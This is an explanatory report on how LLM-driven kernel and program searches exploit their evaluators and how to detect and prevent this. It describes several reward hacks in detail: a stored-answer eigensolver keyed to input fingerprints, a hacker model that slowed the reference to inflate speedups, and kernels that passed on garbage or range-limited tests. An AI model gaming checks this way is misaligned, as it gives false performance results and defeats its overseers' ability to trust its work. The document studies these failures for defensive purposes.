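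AMD's software, ROCm 6, launched the kernel anyway. The kernel read and wrote uninitialised memory through the two arrays and returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds. The output passed the correctness check because a typical softmax value over 16,384 classes is about 0.00006, well below the tolerance of 0.001.

Wafer noticed the problem because the kernel was too fast. By its count, the multiplication alone needs 34 billion operations, and doing them in 0.020 milliseconds would require 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, well above the chip's peak for 32-bit numbers. But the kernel passed again when Wafer re-tested it by hand with its existing checks. It crashed only on the newer ROCm 7, which does not launch kernels that request too much shared memory.

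Wafer then added a check that exposes the kernel on the old software too. It runs a kernel several times with the same input and random seed, and requires the outputs to match bit for bit. The garbage varies between runs, so this kernel fails. Wafer's earlier checks also ran each kernel several times to compare timings, but discarded the outputs.

Comparing runs can't reveal an error that repeats exactly. The ReLU kernel gives the same wrong answer every time, and so does a kernel that always returns zeros.

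The comparison can also reject correct kernels, because the order of additions affects rounding. In FP32, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. If threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, the result can vary slightly between runs even though it is always accurate enough.

### Asking how the winner did it

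GPU MODE, an online community that runs kernel competitions, held a contest for eigendecomposition on NVIDIA's B200. For each symmetric matrix A, a program had to find a matrix Q of eigenvectors and a diagonal matrix Λ such that A = QΛQᵀ. One entry averaged 1.203 milliseconds over 13 workloads, while the second-place entry averaged 7.100.

The entrant asked the AI agent behind the entry how it had done this. The agent, Twinkle, gives the answer in *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*:

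1. Before starting the timer, the evaluator ran the program on copies of the test matrices and checked the answers.
2. The program solved these matrices properly and stored the answers. It labelled each answer with a fingerprint made from the input's size and 256 of its numbers.
3. The evaluator started the timer and ran the program on the same matrices.
4. The program recognised the fingerprints and returned the stored answers.

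The evaluator cleared the chip's L2 cache before each timed run, but this did not affect answers the program had stored elsewhere. The program spent most of the 1.2 milliseconds making the fingerprint. Twinkle's best solver without stored answers averaged 29.9 milliseconds, about 25 times as long.

No check of the output could have caught this, because every answer was a correct eigendecomposition. A minimum runtime based on memory traffic probably wouldn't have caught it either, because a B200 needs only about 0.17 milliseconds to read the input and write the eigenvectors for the main workload of 640 matrices. A minimum based on arithmetic is hard to set because the number of operations depends on the method.

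The file name contained the word "reuse", and simple experiments would have exposed the entry. Twinkle suggests comparing a program's first call with later ones, or changing numbers that the fingerprint doesn't include. On the main workload, the fingerprint used about one number in 655,000. If the evaluator had changed only numbers outside the fingerprint, the program would have returned the answer for the old matrices.

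By 13 July 2026, the entry was gone from the ranking and the leader's time was 6.6 milliseconds. Twinkle does not say who removed the entry.

Experts can't examine every entry this closely in a large contest. The three AMD contests that Baslak and colleagues studied received 182,798 submissions in 32 days, or about 5,700 a day. Their system, KernelGuard, combines rules written by experts, a conservative check against hardware limits and an LLM judge that can use tools. When the judge flags an exploit with high confidence, the finding becomes a fixed rule that takes little compute to run.

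Baslak and colleagues observed exploits in 3.45% of submissions before they introduced KernelGuard and in 0.37% afterwards. Some participants may have stopped cheating, while others may have switched to exploits that KernelGuard doesn't recognise. The two rates can't show how much of the drop came from each.

### Having language models read the code

Compiling and testing a kernel takes at least a minute, so the September 2025 system by Lange and colleagues had language models review the code first. These reviews do not need a GPU, and many can run in parallel. Three LLM verifiers read each batch of eight proposals, and only the four best were tested on the GPU.

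The verifier for compilation errors was 82% accurate, the one for memory errors 80% and the one for numerical errors 73%. Each was tuned on only 30 kernels, half of them correct, so guessing would have given 50%. The gap between 82% and 73% amounts to fewer than three kernels and could easily be due to chance. Still, filtering with the verifiers raised the share of valid kernels for forward passes from 55–70% to 80–85%.

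These verifiers looked for ordinary mistakes. The same accuracy would cause many false alarms in a search for exploits, because exploits are much rarer. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of honest submissions and 80% of exploits, and 3.45% of submissions contain an exploit, as in the AMD contests. Out of 10,000 submissions:

- 345 contain an exploit, and the judge flags 276 of them.
- 9,655 are honest, and the judge flags 1,931 of them.

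Only one flag in eight would be correct.

Accuracy can be much lower on exploits that are meant to be subtle. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested models on 517 transcripts of coding sessions, about half of which contained reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, with instructions to avoid obvious hacks, and software engineers checked them. The best model, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it judged one transcript at a time and 63% when it saw several together. Macro F1 averages performance on hacked and honest transcripts, so flipping a coin would score about 50%.

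The improvement from seeing several transcripts is encouraging for program search, where a judge can compare a suspicious candidate with others for the same task. But the transcripts were synthetic and did not focus on kernels, so the scores may not carry over.

A second judge may not help much if it makes the same mistakes as the first. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, the judges Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs. On a small set of 25 mostly difficult cases, each matched the human verdict in only 19. The two judges agreed on 23 of the 25, but the human disagreed with them on five of those.

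The software around the judge can also cause false alarms. *When the AI Safety Net Catches the Wrong Fish*, a participant's account of METR's Kernel Reward Hacking Challenge, describes a prefix-sum kernel that used a standard setting for hiding memory delays. The kernel passed every correctness test, and Claude's written review found no evidence of reward hacking. The system then flagged the kernel for reward hacking anyway and barred it from the leaderboard. The setting hadn't made the kernel faster, as it scored about 423,000 elements per second against a baseline of about 430,000. This is one person's report of one case, but the contradiction suggests that the review was right and a later step misread it.

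GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software, checks finished attempts with an LLM judge called HackDetector. The judge, GPT-5, receives the tests, an expert's solution, the model's solution and a list of criteria, and the majority of several independent verdicts decides. HackDetector classified about 30% of attempts as reward hacks, and hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18% of all attempts. Only 1% to 5% of attempts were hacks that also met the benchmark's speed requirement, which is 95% of the expert's speedup. The developers tuned HackDetector by checking hundreds of hacks it had flagged, which helps reduce false alarms but gives little information about the hacks it misses.

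Carefully reading a program's code can reveal flaws that tests miss, as in one GSO case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to speed up selecting rows from a table. Consecutive rows are much faster to fetch, and the model's program decided whether the requested rows were consecutive by checking only the first, middle and last row numbers. A request for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4 therefore returns rows 0 to 4. A random test would almost never include such a request.

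Lin and colleagues found that some submissions to SOL-ExecBench stored compiled machine code as text and loaded it at run time, so a reviewer had no source code to read.

Reading the code doesn't reveal every fault. In Gallego's experiment, the Opus 4.7 kernel with small lookup tables slowed to 0.34x on the held-out configuration, although its code had no branch for the tested settings. A reader might suspect such a slowdown, but measuring the kernel on a held-out configuration is a much more reliable way to detect it.

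### Strengths and weaknesses of each method

| Method | Time and cost | False alarms | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware limit | One calculation per task and array size, then almost free | Correct shortcuts that the calculation doesn't allow for | False speedups within the limit |
| Repeated runs compared bit for bit | A few extra runs per kernel | Kernels that add numbers in a varying order | Errors that repeat exactly, and stored answers |
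| Held-out configurations | Extra tests and a new reference answer | Good kernels with no room to improve on the new setting | Faults that appear only in other settings |
| Expert reading | Slow and expensive | Disagreements about what the rules allow | Hidden code, and slowdowns that depend on the compiler |
| LLM judge | Fast and easy to run in parallel | Unusual but legitimate code | Subtle exploits, plus everything an expert can't see |

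Automatic checks are practical for every candidate, while expert reading makes sense mainly for winners. Lin and colleagues' system checks all submissions automatically, and people review any kernel that is about to become a new baseline. Scaling Intelligence Lab also recommends carefully inspecting high-scoring kernels, even if they have passed automatic checks.

### How many cases go unnoticed?

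A substantial number of faulty results have probably gone undetected, because the known cases are weighted towards exploits that were easy to notice. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs with speedups above 1,000x, which came from exploiting the evaluator's reuse of inputs. Speedups that large invite suspicion, whereas Agarwal and colleagues believed their false 1.74x softmax speedup for two days.

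The eigensolver entry would have been much harder to notice if it had stored fewer answers. Without stored answers, it took 107 milliseconds on the main workload, and its geometric mean across the 13 workloads, which determined the ranking, was 29.9 milliseconds. If it had used a stored answer only on the main workload, cutting that time to 1 millisecond, the mean would have fallen by a factor of 107^(1/13), or 1.43, to about 21 milliseconds. That is still more than three times the leader's 6.6 milliseconds, so nobody would have had much reason to ask how the program worked.

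A filter for impossible results can make faulty results harder to detect if it runs during the search. Suppose the hardware allows a speedup of at most 3x and the best legitimate kernel reaches 1.5x. The filter removes an exploit that scores 50x, but one that scores 2.9x passes and outranks the legitimate kernel. The search then returns a false but plausible result, even though no model tried to avoid detection.

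A very large speedup can also be real. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* reports a 280x speedup for a workload with a single token (a word or part of a word). A slow baseline can make a large speedup possible, so rejecting every result above 100x would discard some real improvements.

Researchers could estimate the number of missed exploits by comparing two detection methods. Suppose runtime checks find 60 exploits and an LLM judge finds 40, with 20 found by both. The judge then found a third of the exploits that the runtime checks caught. If it also found a third of all exploits, there are 120 in total. The two methods together found 80, so they missed about 40.

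This estimate assumes that the two methods are independent and that every submission they flag is a real exploit. In practice, both methods probably catch crude exploits easily, which would make the estimate too low. False alarms that only one method raises would make it too high. Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions using runtime checks and an LLM judge, but they report only the combined total. If they published how many submissions both methods flagged, and checked a sample of the flags by hand, readers could roughly estimate how many exploits got through.

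## Which defences work, and can formal proof replace testing?

Simple changes to the evaluator stop many known exploits. The most useful are isolating the candidate program and testing both its correctness and its speed on cases it can't predict. Formal proof can replace testing only for checking whether a kernel computes what its specification says. Measuring speedup still requires a timer and a baseline, and current proof systems either ignore rounding errors or reject many of the reorderings that make kernels fast.

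### Keeping the candidate away from the evaluator

*CANN Bench*, the benchmark for Huawei's Ascend chips, bases its defences on four principles:

| Principle | Exploits it targets | Main checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The measured program must be the submitted kernel | Calling a ready-made library | No credit for speed unless the evaluator sees the submitted kernel run |
| The work must stay on the target chip | Computing the answer on the CPU | The data must remain on the chip |
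| Every case must produce a real output | Placeholders and stored answers | Strict type check, a new process for each operator, hidden test cases |
| The evaluator must control the measurement | Altered timing functions | Reject the run if anything has changed the timer |

These checks add little overhead beyond the time to start extra processes. Some gaps remain, since the benchmark restricts programs that use several streams and relies on people to review precompiled code. The benchmark's paper reports no attempt to break the defences, so their effectiveness is unknown.

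The evaluator can also rerun a successful kernel on new inputs, made by adding 0.01 to every number, but this check is off by default. A program that looks up stored answers by memory address would return an old answer and fail. The eigensolver that identified its inputs by a fingerprint would pass, because it solved new matrices correctly. The evaluator would have to time that program on inputs it had not processed before to catch it.

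The repairs to KernelBench dealt with measurement and bad tasks. Scaling Intelligence Lab resized the arrays so that most single operations and short sequences take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The old ReLU task took 13 microseconds. If 5 of those were spent launching the kernel, doing the actual work twice as fast would have given a speedup of only 1.44x. The same improvement on the enlarged task would give almost exactly 2x.

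The lab also reordered operations that cancelled each other out, such as a softmax over a single value, which had made Sakana's 124x kernel possible. It added a function that draws test inputs from several distributions, including some with negative numbers and some with extreme values. But this function is optional, so the faulty ReLU kernel that Zhang and colleagues describe still passed the standard test. The repairs evidently missed the three tasks whose output is always zero.

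### Designing the score

Even when the timer and verifier work, a search can exploit the way the evaluator combines its measurements. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, warns that when a score adds up several goals, AlphaEvolve may push one as far as it can and ignore the rest. Google recommends lowering that goal's weight, which may take two or three trial runs to get right.

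Penalties can fail in a similar way. Suppose a scheduling program gains 50 points by overloading a machine, and the evaluator subtracts 10 times the penalty weight. With a weight of 1, the program still gains 40 points overall. With a weight of 6, it loses 10 points, but a later program that gains 100 points from the same violation would still gain 40 overall. If an overloaded machine makes the schedule useless, rejecting the program outright is safer.

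Google recommends penalising such solutions much more heavily and, if that fails, stating in the prompt that they are invalid. The statement alone doesn't change which programs score best, and most of the similar instructions METR tried on o3 had little effect.

For numerical loopholes, Google Cloud advises fixing random seeds during the search and testing the winning programs on held-out data. It also suggests running each program twice on the same input, rejecting code that contains risky functions such as `eval`, and hiding the scoring code from the model. Its guidance gives no evidence of how well these measures work.

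The formula can also limit how much a false time is worth. *CANN Bench* gives each case a performance score of

score = (T_base − T_limit) / ((T_cand − T_limit) + (T_base − T_limit))

where T_base is the baseline's time, T_limit the hardware limit and T_cand the candidate's time. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the hardware limit scores 1. With a baseline of 10 milliseconds and a limit of 2, a false time of 0.1 milliseconds scores 1.3, whereas its speedup would be 100x.

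This protection disappears when the baseline is close to the limit. If the baseline takes 3 milliseconds and the limit is 2, a false time of 1.1 milliseconds scores 10, and the score grows without bound as the time falls towards 1. The benchmark flags any time below the limit for review but doesn't cap the score. A single false result could therefore still dominate a search that used this formula without a cap.

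### Tests that the search can't anticipate

A held-out test works only if the model can't guess what is in it. Gallego turned the kernel experiment into six design rules:

1. Check the task description for leaks, like those in the cryptography tasks.
2. Don't rely on settings from a short public list, such as standard hash lengths. For sizes, avoid the obvious values. The held-out grids of width 192 and 1,536 exposed GPT-5.5's kernels because the model had prepared for powers of two.
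3. Don't rely on written prohibitions. The sumcheck task forbade building the tested value into the code as a constant. The winning kernel read the value at run time, as required, and then branched on it.
4. Know what each detector misses. A text search for branches on the settings finds explicit special cases cheaply, but not a kernel that slows down because it runs out of fast memory.
5. Measure speed on the held-out case, not just correctness.
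6. Report why each kernel failed, so that readers can tell gaming from a kernel that had no room to improve.

The fifth rule makes the biggest difference to the results. A test of correctness alone would have missed 14 of the 16 winning kernels that failed the held-out test. The rule adds little evaluation time, because the evaluator only times the final kernel and the starting kernel on one more configuration.

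Gallego derived the rules from failures in one set of searches, and tested only the effect of removing the leaks in a separate experiment. The other rules are sensible but untested.

*CANN Bench* partly follows the second rule. At least half of each operator's 20 public cases have awkward row lengths, often prime numbers such as 1,009, and the value ranges include infinities. Another 80 cases per operator are kept hidden on the leaderboard's server. But if people can submit repeatedly and see their scores, they will gradually learn about the hidden cases.

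Input-blind generation hides the test from the model while it writes the kernel. Zhang and colleagues tried this on the four kernels that both LLM judges and the researchers had called hacks. They removed the exact array sizes and the code that generates the inputs, but left a description of how the inputs are arranged. None of the new kernels repeated the old shortcuts.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers don't report what happens when a model retries the same four tasks with the inputs visible. Some of the shortcuts might have disappeared anyway. For example, the hinge-loss kernel's mix-up of rows and columns could have been an ordinary mistake.

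Hiding the inputs also has drawbacks. Someone has to write each task's description by hand, and a model that doesn't know the array sizes can't specialise for them. Zhang and colleagues argue that such specialisation is essential for fast kernels, and they used input-blind prompts only for these four tasks.

### Using one model to attack the evaluator and another to repair it

Developers usually fix an evaluator after someone has exploited it. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automated the search for flaws. They first asked three models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks. The models couldn't see the verifiers, yet they found a way to cheat on 323 tasks (16%).

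The repair process repeats three steps:

1. A "hacker" model tries to pass the verifier without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" model changes the verifier to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly. The change stays only if the honest solution passes.

For KernelBench, the hackers could read the verifier's code, and the fixers shared their repairs across 100 tasks. Speedup is a ratio, so slowing down the reference raises it just as speeding up the kernel does. One hacker exploited this by finding the reference program in Python's memory and making it do extra matrix multiplications, which gave a reported speedup of 93,862x. One of the fixers' repairs blocks this attack by running the reference and the candidate in separate processes.

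Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired verifier on one task, matrix multiplication, with kernels from two stronger models:

| Kernels | Pass rate, original verifier | Pass rate, repaired verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to use a known exploit | 62% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, told to cheat without hints | 76% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, told to cheat without hints | 61% | 0% |
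| Gemini 3.1 Pro, honest attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, honest attempts | 90% | 92% |

The 98% and 92% figures for honest attempts come from a verifier that was repaired after the loop finished. The loop's own version rejected every honest kernel because the fixers had blocked the standard PyTorch function for loading CUDA code. The loop missed this because the researchers, to save time, had used KernelBench's reference program as the solver, and it never calls that function. Using a language model as the solver would probably have revealed the problem.

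Zero successful attacks doesn't mean that the verifier is sound, because an attack counted as successful only if it reached a speedup of at least 12x. An exploit with a believable 3x speedup would have counted as a failure. The attacking models also wrote their kernels only once, and the researchers ran those same kernels against each version of the verifier, so the attackers couldn't adapt. Inside the loop, where the hacker could adapt, it was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds.

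The defence worked better when the hacker could read the verifier's code or the fixers shared repairs. With neither, 52% of the hinted Gemini attacks still worked, compared with 2% with code access and 6% with shared repairs. Designers should therefore show an evaluator's code to the attackers they use to test it, even if they hide the code from the search.

One of the repairs made the random seeds unpredictable, which contradicts Google's advice to keep them fixed. Fixed seeds make scores comparable between rounds but allow a program to memorise the inputs. An evaluator could use fixed seeds during the search and new ones to test the winning program.

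The method did less well on Terminal Bench, whose tasks have little in common. On 77 tasks, the success rate fell from 39% to 17% for attacks without hints and from 50% to 39% for attacks based on known exploits. The repaired verifiers also accepted fewer honest solutions, 65% instead of 76%.

### Testing kernels in real use

Another option is to put the kernel into the software it is meant for and see whether that software gets better. The benchmark by Huang and colleagues, RealisticTritonBench, does this with 31 tasks from code changes that developers had already accepted into PyTorch and two systems for running language models, vLLM and SGLang. A solution has to meet three conditions:

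- It passes as many unit tests as the human developers' version.
- A language model that uses the kernel does no worse on a standard benchmark.
- The time to the first word of a reply and the time for each further word are both at least 98% as good as with the human version.

Averaged over five models, 43% of attempts passed every unit test, but only 19% met all three conditions. Of the kernels that passed every unit test, fewer than half preserved the language model's accuracy. Most of these failures are probably ordinary mistakes, so the figures don't measure how often models exploit the tests.

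Huang and colleagues argue that results for a whole system are hard to fake. That seems right for a kernel that skips its work, because the language model would produce bad text. But the speed of any one kernel has little effect on these results. If a kernel takes up 5% of the running time, doubling its speed makes the system only 2.6% faster. The same kernel could take 40% longer than the human version and still meet the 98% threshold.

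These tests also take a lot of work to build. Producing 31 tasks required going through about 2,000 code changes by hand and fixing many of the software environments individually. Running such a test on every candidate in a search would hardly be practical, but a developer could run it on the winner.

### How a proof covers every input

A test checks a program on particular inputs, while a proof can cover all possible inputs. An equivalence checker can run the reference and the kernel on symbols instead of numbers. If the reference computes 2(a + b) and the kernel computes 2a + 2b, the checker can use algebra to prove that they agree for all a and b. For ReLU, the reference computes max(x, 0), while the faulty kernel returns x. These expressions aren't equivalent, so the proof fails even if nobody thought to test negative numbers.

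Turing's result rules out a procedure that decides equivalence for every pair of programs, but a checker can restrict itself to certain kinds of program or refuse the cases it can't decide. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presents a sound checker called Volta. For a defined class of kernels it is also complete, meaning it can confirm every correct one. Volta handles convolutions, matrix multiplications and several kinds of attention.

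Other systems use a proof assistant, a program that checks a mathematical proof step by step. A language model can write the proof, because the proof assistant rejects any step that doesn't follow. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *LARK*, use the proof assistant Lean:

1. Before any kernel arrives, experts define in Lean how the GPU and each of its operations behave, and compare the definitions with real hardware.
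2. A fixed program translates the kernel into these definitions.
3. Lean checks that no thread writes to a memory location while another thread may be reading or writing it.
4. A language model groups the kernel's instructions into segments, such as loops, and proves that the grouping doesn't change the result.
5. The model proves that the segments together compute the same function as the PyTorch reference.

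The third step can find errors that testing might never reveal. In one example, threads copy part of a matrix into shared memory, use it and then overwrite it with the next part. A barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for one another, should come before they overwrite it. Without the barrier, nothing guarantees that a fast thread won't replace numbers that a slower one has yet to read. The kernel can still pass every test, because on a particular chip the slower thread may always finish in time.

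The proof must also hold for any initial contents of memory outside the inputs, so a kernel that relies on an answer the reference left in memory can't pass.

### How many kernels can these systems verify?

LARK's results depend heavily on the model that writes the proofs. On twelve single operations, GLM 5.3 verified ten kernels written in PTX, NVIDIA's low-level language, and nine in CUDA. On five harder kernels that combine several operations, GLM 5.3 verified one and Claude Opus 5.5 verified all five. The successful Opus proofs took an average of 107 million input tokens per kernel, while GLM 5.3 used about 315 million for each single-operation PTX kernel.

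Zhang, Nie and colleagues also adapted ten kernels from widely used open-source projects, and LARK verified nine of them. It rejected the remaining kernel because one thread could read a number while another was writing it, a harmless flaw because the kernel never uses that number. The proofs apply only to the adapted code, and the adaptations changed the meaning of nine of the ten kernels, in some cases by treating a 64-bit index as a 32-bit one.

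In a test of LARK itself, it rejected all 42 faulty kernels, each made by introducing a single error into a verified kernel, such as removing a barrier or changing a plus sign to a minus. That result alone is compatible with a false-acceptance rate of up to 7% (at 95% confidence), which is far too high for a long search. The main reason to trust LARK is that Lean checks every proof.

*ProofWright* (2025) takes much less time, about three minutes per kernel on average. It uses language models to prove that CUDA kernels use memory safely, that their threads don't conflict and that they compute the right function. But *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) points out that a language model also translates the kernel into the form that the proof is about. If the translation is wrong, the proof can be valid but apply to a different program.

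### Exact numbers or rounded ones

LARK's proofs treat numbers as exact, but GPUs round them. LARK would accept the inaccurate variance formula from GPT-5.5's group normalisation kernel, because the formula is correct in exact arithmetic. A kernel that silently converted its inputs to FP16 could also pass. Reduced precision was the largest category of exploit in NVIDIA's count, so LARK's users still need numerical tests.

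Browne and colleagues wrote a system that reasons about rounded 32-bit numbers. They tried it on 30 KernelBench problems, with up to five attempts each:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proved equivalent to PyTorch | 30 | 18 |
| Proved safe in memory use and threading | 23 | 23 |
| Both, for the same kernel | 22 | 11 |

The system detected differences that ordinary tests would almost certainly miss. Floating-point numbers include both 0 and −0, and one of Opus 5's ReLU steps returned −0 where PyTorch returns 0. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax used a maximum function that ignores NaN, while PyTorch's passes NaN on. The checker rejected that kernel in all five attempts. Whether either difference matters depends on the application.

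Exactness makes fast kernels harder to verify because these proofs include the order in which a kernel adds numbers in the specification. Fast kernels usually change that order by splitting a long sum among many threads. Browne and colleagues say they weren't trying to produce fast kernels. For a program search, the most useful proof would show that the kernel's rounding error stays below a stated limit for every input, and neither system proves that.

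Both systems also rest on unproved assumptions. LARK's users must trust its model of the GPU, the Lean version of the PyTorch reference (which an AI agent wrote) and Lean itself. Browne and colleagues trust their translation from CUDA and an automatic solver that handles the easier proofs. They also assume that PyTorch and the kernel compute functions such as the exponential identically, which may not hold on different hardware. A mistake in any of these could let an incorrect kernel through, although there is much less to trust than the code of every new kernel.

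### A proof is only as good as its specification

Suppose someone wrote a formal specification for ReLU from KernelBench's tests and stated that every input lies between 0 and 1. The kernel that returns its input unchanged would then be provably correct, because it gives the right answer for every input the specification covers.

In the extreme case, the conditions contradict each other. If a specification covers only inputs that are both above 1 and below 0, every kernel satisfies it, since no such input exists. LARK includes a proof that at least one starting state meets its conditions, which rules out such a contradiction. It also takes its conditions from the task, so the model can't weaken them. Browne and colleagues have the model write some of the conditions for memory safety. They tell it to assume as little as possible, but nothing enforces this.

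A specification can also be accurate but pointless. GPT-5.5 returned constant zeros for the three KernelBench tasks whose output is always zero. Formal verification would correctly accept those kernels because they meet the specification.

The following table applies LARK's definitions to cases from earlier sections. These are predictions, as nobody has run LARK on these kernels:

| Kernel | Would an exact-number proof reject it? | What else could reveal the problem |
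| --- | --- | --- |
| Returns an answer left in memory | Yes | Running the candidate before the reference |
| ReLU kernel that returns its input | Yes, if the specification includes negative numbers | Negative test inputs |
| Secretly computes in FP16 | No | Tight numerical tests or reading the code |
| Correct, but slow outside the tested sizes | No | Timing it on new sizes |
| Constant output for a pointless task | No | A better task |

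Proofs also say nothing about running time, so they can't expose a faulty timer or a slow baseline.

Proving every candidate correct in a long search would be impractical at the token usage LARK reports. A user could instead run the search with ordinary tests and then try to prove the top-scoring kernel correct, moving down the ranking after each failure. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidates and a false-acceptance rate of 1 in 1,000, about one false kernel would rank above the genuine ones on average, so the user would need about two proof attempts to reach a genuine kernel.

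But a failed proof doesn't show that the kernel is wrong. No model could verify LARK's kernel for depthwise convolution, a common operation in image networks. On NVIDIA's chips, the attempts failed because the proof was too hard, not because anyone found an error. A user who keeps only proven kernels may end up with a slower one because it is easier to verify.

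## What happens when discovered programs are put to use?

Programs found by LLM-guided search now run in Google's data centres and Meta's advertising systems, and both companies report large savings. There seems to be no public record of such a program passing its tests, going into service and then causing an outage or a security flaw. But in Google's best-documented deployments, either the search couldn't change the results of a computation or experts checked the winning program separately. The lack of reported failures in those deployments is therefore weak evidence about programs that people release solely because they scored well.

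### AlphaEvolve inside Google

Google's Borg software assigns computing jobs to machines. A machine can run out of processors while it still has plenty of free memory, which then goes to waste. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that ranks the machines able to take a job, and Novikov and colleagues print the winner. If a job would use a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory,

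score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory:

| Machine | Free before the job | c | m | Score | Free after the job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 | 2 processors, 8 GB |
| B | 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.9 | 2 processors, 56 GB |

The rule picks A, because B would be left with far more memory than two processors are likely to need.

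During the search, a simulator scored each rule on past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winning rule on recent workloads that the search hadn't seen, deployed it on all of Google's machines and measured the effect again. On average it recovers 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. When they announced it in May 2025, it had been in service for more than a year. A bad rule could have wasted capacity, but it couldn't have sent a job to a machine unable to run it, because Borg excludes those machines before applying the rule.

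A kernel used to train Gemini had similar protection. It multiplies matrices on TPUs, Google's AI chips, and AlphaEvolve could change only how the kernel divides each matrix into tiles. A poor choice would slow the kernel without changing the mathematical operation. The researchers collected array shapes from the kernel's users, then used half in the search and the other half for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, which implies that the kernel had taken up about 5% of that time.

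The other two projects did allow changes that could produce wrong results, so people had to check them:

| Project | Reported gain | Checks after or alongside the search | Likely effect of a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Borg's ranking rule | 0.7% of capacity | Unseen workloads, then measurements in service | Wasted capacity |
| Gemini kernel's tiling | 23% faster kernel | Unseen array shapes | Slower training |
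| TPU arithmetic circuit | Unneeded bits removed | Verification, including by the chip's designers | Wrong arithmetic in finished chips |
| FlashAttention kernel | 32% faster kernel, 15% for the code around it | Random inputs, then expert confirmation for all inputs | Wrong model outputs |

The circuit change was correct, but Google's chip-design software later found the same improvement independently, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was only to find it earlier.

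In an impact report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues describe much wider use. Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design TPUs, and it built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into the next generation. Chief scientist Jeff Dean calls that design "counterintuitive". AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for merging stored files in Spanner, Google's database, which reduced the data written per request by 20%. It found better cache policies in two days, where earlier work had taken months. Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic used it to improve its delivery routing by 10.4%.

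The impact report gives almost no detail about how the programs were checked before these uses. This matters especially for the cache policies, because the evolved cache heuristics in *Vulcan* all understated how much memory they needed. Google may well have tested its policies thoroughly, but outsiders can't tell from a list of gains.

### Encryption and advertising

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of checks. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it, but it is extremely slow. AlphaEvolve cut the time for a central operation in one scheme from 10 milliseconds to 4.

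The evaluator encrypted random inputs, ran the candidate on them, decrypted the result and compared it with the right answer. It also rejected encryption settings that were too weak by a standard estimate, and ran long chains of operations to catch settings that could cause decryption to fail. For a second encryption scheme, it used a hidden set of test cases.

Even this evaluator's tests at first missed some values in the lookup table that one routine uses to get an answer from three input bits. Gorantala and colleagues extended the tests to cover every value, and they cite the gap as a reason thorough tests are needed to prevent reward hacking. They don't describe a candidate that exploited it.

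The largest gain came from removing a conversion between number formats, which cut the time from about 6.3 milliseconds to 3.4. This is safe because the numbers at that point lie between 0 and 255, all of which the BF16 format stores exactly. That range follows from the encryption method, so it also holds in real use, whereas the ReLU kernel that returned its input relied on the limited range of its test data. If a developer later changed the encryption method so that larger numbers occurred, the shortcut could silently produce errors, since BF16 would round 257 to 256, for example.

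A programmer reviews the best program before it goes into the encryption library. Gorantala and colleagues would like software to do more of this review by proving that the old and new code are equivalent, but they call that an unsolved research problem.

Meta uses program search on a much larger scale. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that Meta's system of the same name writes kernels for hundreds of models that serve billions of people, with speedups of 1.2x to 17x over PyTorch. The search scores each kernel against compiled PyTorch, a stronger baseline than KernelBench's, and gives zero to any kernel that fails a comparison with the reference. Meta also reports a perfect pass rate on KernelBench, but this adds little evidence that the kernels are correct because KernelBench's standard check can accept wrong ones.

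### Have deployed programs caused harm?

The closest evidence comes from *FastKernels* (2026), a benchmark that puts generated kernels into software for running AI models. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. Individual kernels ran up to 6.6x as fast, but the whole system ran at most 1.25x as fast. A 6.6x kernel speedup would produce a 1.25x overall speedup if the kernel had taken 24% of the running time. These failures occurred in a benchmark and harmed nobody, but a company that released the winning sets based on their kernel scores would have had problems with 80% of them.

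Another benchmark, *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026), classified 683 failures. In 257 of them, the kernel compiled, ran and returned an array of the right shape but with the wrong numbers. A numerical test caught these errors, but a company that checked only whether the code ran would have released the kernels.

There is more evidence of harm from AI-written code in general. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) covers a report that four in five organisations have had outages because of such code. That figure isn't specific to programs selected by an evaluator's score, so it is weak evidence about evaluator exploitation.

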